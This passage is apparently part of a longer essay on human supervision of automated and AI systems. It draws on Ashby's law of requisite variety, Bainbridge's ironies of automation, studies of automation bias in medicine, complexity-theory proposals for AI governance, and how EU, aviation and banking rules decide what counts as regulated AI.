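When an automated system is hard to understand, organisations often put a person in charge of it. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), published his law of requisite variety, which describes a limit on what any supervisor can achieve.

Suppose D different disturbances can occur and the supervisor has R possible responses. Suppose also that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each outcome can then arise from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so

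number of possible outcomes ≥ D/R.

With 60 kinds of disturbance and six responses, the supervisor cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below ten. If only one outcome is acceptable, she will sometimes fail, however skilled she is.

She can improve her chances by gaining more responses, or the company can reduce the number of disturbances, for example by taking away an agent's permission to delete databases. Such limits matter more for an agent that chooses its own methods, like Kiro, than for a scoring network that can only produce a number between 0 and 1.

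An emergency stop can deal with many different disturbances because stopping produces much the same outcome whatever went wrong. Ashby's law does not apply here, because it assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. A halt can therefore work without a diagnosis, but it also stops everything useful.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom do a job by hand lose the skill. They then have to step in when conditions are most unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most investment in operator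 training.

Recent medical studies support her. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

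In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This suggests the doctors had lost some skill, but the study was not a randomised experiment, and other changes during those months may have contributed.

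Supervision sometimes works. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A fraud investigator may therefore add most to decisions she could have made well herself, and there will be fewer of these as models improve.

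None of this requires machine learning, since Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation. A learned component makes the supervisor's job harder if she can't find out when it is likely to be wrong. An operator can study the rule a hand-written controller follows, but the radiologists had to judge each suggestion by looking at the image again.

A supervisor who cannot control the system may still take the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman with a bicycle after its automated system failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. EASA also accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic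 in abnormal conditions.

### Policies from complexity theory

Two recent papers argue that governments should regulate AI as a complex system. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recommend that regulators act early and on a large scale, keep adapting their rules, and accept incomplete evidence when waiting would be dangerous. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which helps most before anyone knows how serious the disease is.

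Kolt and colleagues' argument for acting early depends on how harm grows. If harm doubles every day, a ten-day delay multiplies it by about 1,000 (2^10 = 1,024), while the burden of precautions may grow only in proportion to time. Acting early is then worthwhile even if the danger is uncertain. The argument is much weaker if harm stays constant or grows slowly. They therefore tell regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, and they consider isolated systems less dangerous.

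Some failures happen too fast for this kind of regulation. Only a safeguard already built into the market could have stopped the 2010 Flash Crash in time. Regulators can require such safeguards, but they would have the same reason to require them for trading programs written by people.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) criticises laws that sort AI systems into risk categories. He imagines a law with strict requirements for high-risk systems that make decisions about people. A company responds by splitting one such system into a filter, a recommendation and a human review, each of which falls below the legal threshold. Each part passes its audit, but the combined system still discriminates. Paz recommends that regulators map how the parts and the organisations interact, simulate a policy before adopting it, and treat every rule as provisional.

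His scenario is plausible but invented, and he gives no data on how often companies divide a decision process this way. He also concludes that better risk assessment cannot solve the problem, which doesn't follow from the example. A law could define the regulated system as the whole decision process, so the company would gain nothing by dividing it.

The two papers also disagree about early action. Kolt and colleagues worry that regulators will wait too long, while Paz warns that early rules can push a system onto a path that is hard to leave. Complexity theory alone can't determine which danger is greater in a particular case.

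Most of what Kolt and colleagues recommend would suit any critical system, and they openly borrow from climate policy, finance and public health. A few of their proposals apply especially to AI. They suggest that regulators may have to rely on automated oversight because people cannot check enough decisions, and that regulators should sometimes act on the first results of tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also describe two risks that come from learning: defects in one model can spread to every product built on it, and models can learn errors from text that earlier models wrote. But their three general principles offer no specific remedy for either, such as a limit on how many banks may depend on the same model.

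### Should AI have to explain more than people do?

In 2019, John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that critics often hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. People's explanations are incomplete too, but we accept "I refused the loan because the applicant had missed several payments" without asking what happened in the banker's brain. Zerilli and his colleagues think AI should provide the same kind of explanation, and that it would often be unnecessary to demand details of its internal workings.

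Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that some situations justify a stricter demand, and applied their argument to automated transport, among other things. Driving illustrates why one might agree. If a driver misses a stop sign, other people can guess that she was distracted or that a tree was in the way. But if a few stickers on a sign cause a network to miss it, people can't predict from ordinary experience which other signs it will miss. Engineers may need to study its internal workings to find out. The same model may also be driving thousands of cars, whereas one distracted driver endangers only the people around her.

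These positions conflict less if we ask what the explanation is for. A customer who wants to challenge a refusal needs the main reasons and a way to correct mistakes, whether a person or a model made the decision. An engineer who has to prevent the next failure needs more. She knows in general how people get tired or misread documents, but has no similar knowledge of a new network. It is therefore reasonable for her to ask for more evidence about the network, and she can ask for less as testing shows when it fails.

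Both sides mainly compare AI with people, but ordinary software belongs in the comparison too. When Horizon, a conventional accounting system, showed money missing from local branches, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran them. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. These branch operators could not inspect the system, and English courts presumed that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The accused needed an explanation as much as someone turned down because of a neural network's output would.

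An accused branch manager or a refused customer should therefore have the same right to reasons from any system with such serious effects. The work engineers must do to provide those reasons can depend on the component. For Horizon, they could have searched the code and transaction records for errors. For a large neural network, they might have to experiment with the inputs or trace its features, and might still not find a reliable answer. If a decision requires reliable reasons, the company should use a component that allows engineers to provide them.

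### What triggers the current rules

| Rules | What triggers them | What happens to a written component doing the same job? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules in the EU AI Act | Both technology and function | Often exempt, though some written systems count as AI |
| Aviation certification | Function sets the level of safety, and technology affects the evidence | It must meet the same level with conventional evidence |
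| UK bank rules on models | Mainly function | It may count as a model, and if not, banks should consider similar checks |
| EU data protection rules on automated decisions | Function | The same rules apply |

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. The Act's introduction excludes programs that only follow rules defined by people, so the payment company's 40 rules would probably fall outside the definition and the neural network inside it. But the definition does not simply separate written from learned components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists expert systems and other symbolic AI among the types of AI. An expert system can draw conclusions from knowledge that people wrote down, and a person may be able to read all of that knowledge.

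A system must also be used for certain purposes to count as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The Act treats systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the company's network would probably not be high-risk. If the company used a similar network to decide who could have a credit card, that network probably would be high-risk.

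For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly, but not an explanation of every weight. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. The mammogram experiment suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

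Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

For products, oversight depends largely on whether the AI is a "safety component". Under the 2026 amendment, the system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to assist users or improve efficiency doesn't qualify. The test therefore depends more on function than on technology, but it relies on the function the provider intended. As Leveson's method shows, a component with no safety purpose can still help cause an accident.

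Aviation regulators base safety requirements on the consequences of failure, so software that advises on altitude must be equally safe whether it was trained or written by hand. EASA says introducing AI cannot lower expectations of safety, and it asks for extra evidence because data and training shape an AI component's behaviour. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending its AI guidance to symbolic AI. Regulators would then need to distinguish symbolic AI from conventional software, even when people wrote both.

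Bank supervisors began regulating models long before neural networks were common in banking. In 2011, US supervisors defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into estimates, which could be a spreadsheet formula or a neural network. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected large banks since May 2024 to consider controls similar to those for models when complex written rules affect important decisions, even if the rules do not count as models. A bank with 193 interacting fraud rules might have to check them much as it would check a neural network.

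When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on people, the EU's data protection law gives them rights, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. These rights apply whether the logic was written by people or learned from data. A company could avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements by replacing a learned credit model with simple written rules, but it would still have to give customers an explanation.

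The AI Act's exemption for existing systems is also hard to apply to learned components. High-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Rewriting half of a credit-scoring program clearly changes its design, but retraining a network every night may change every weight while the design stays the same. Regulators will have to decide when retraining amounts to a different system.
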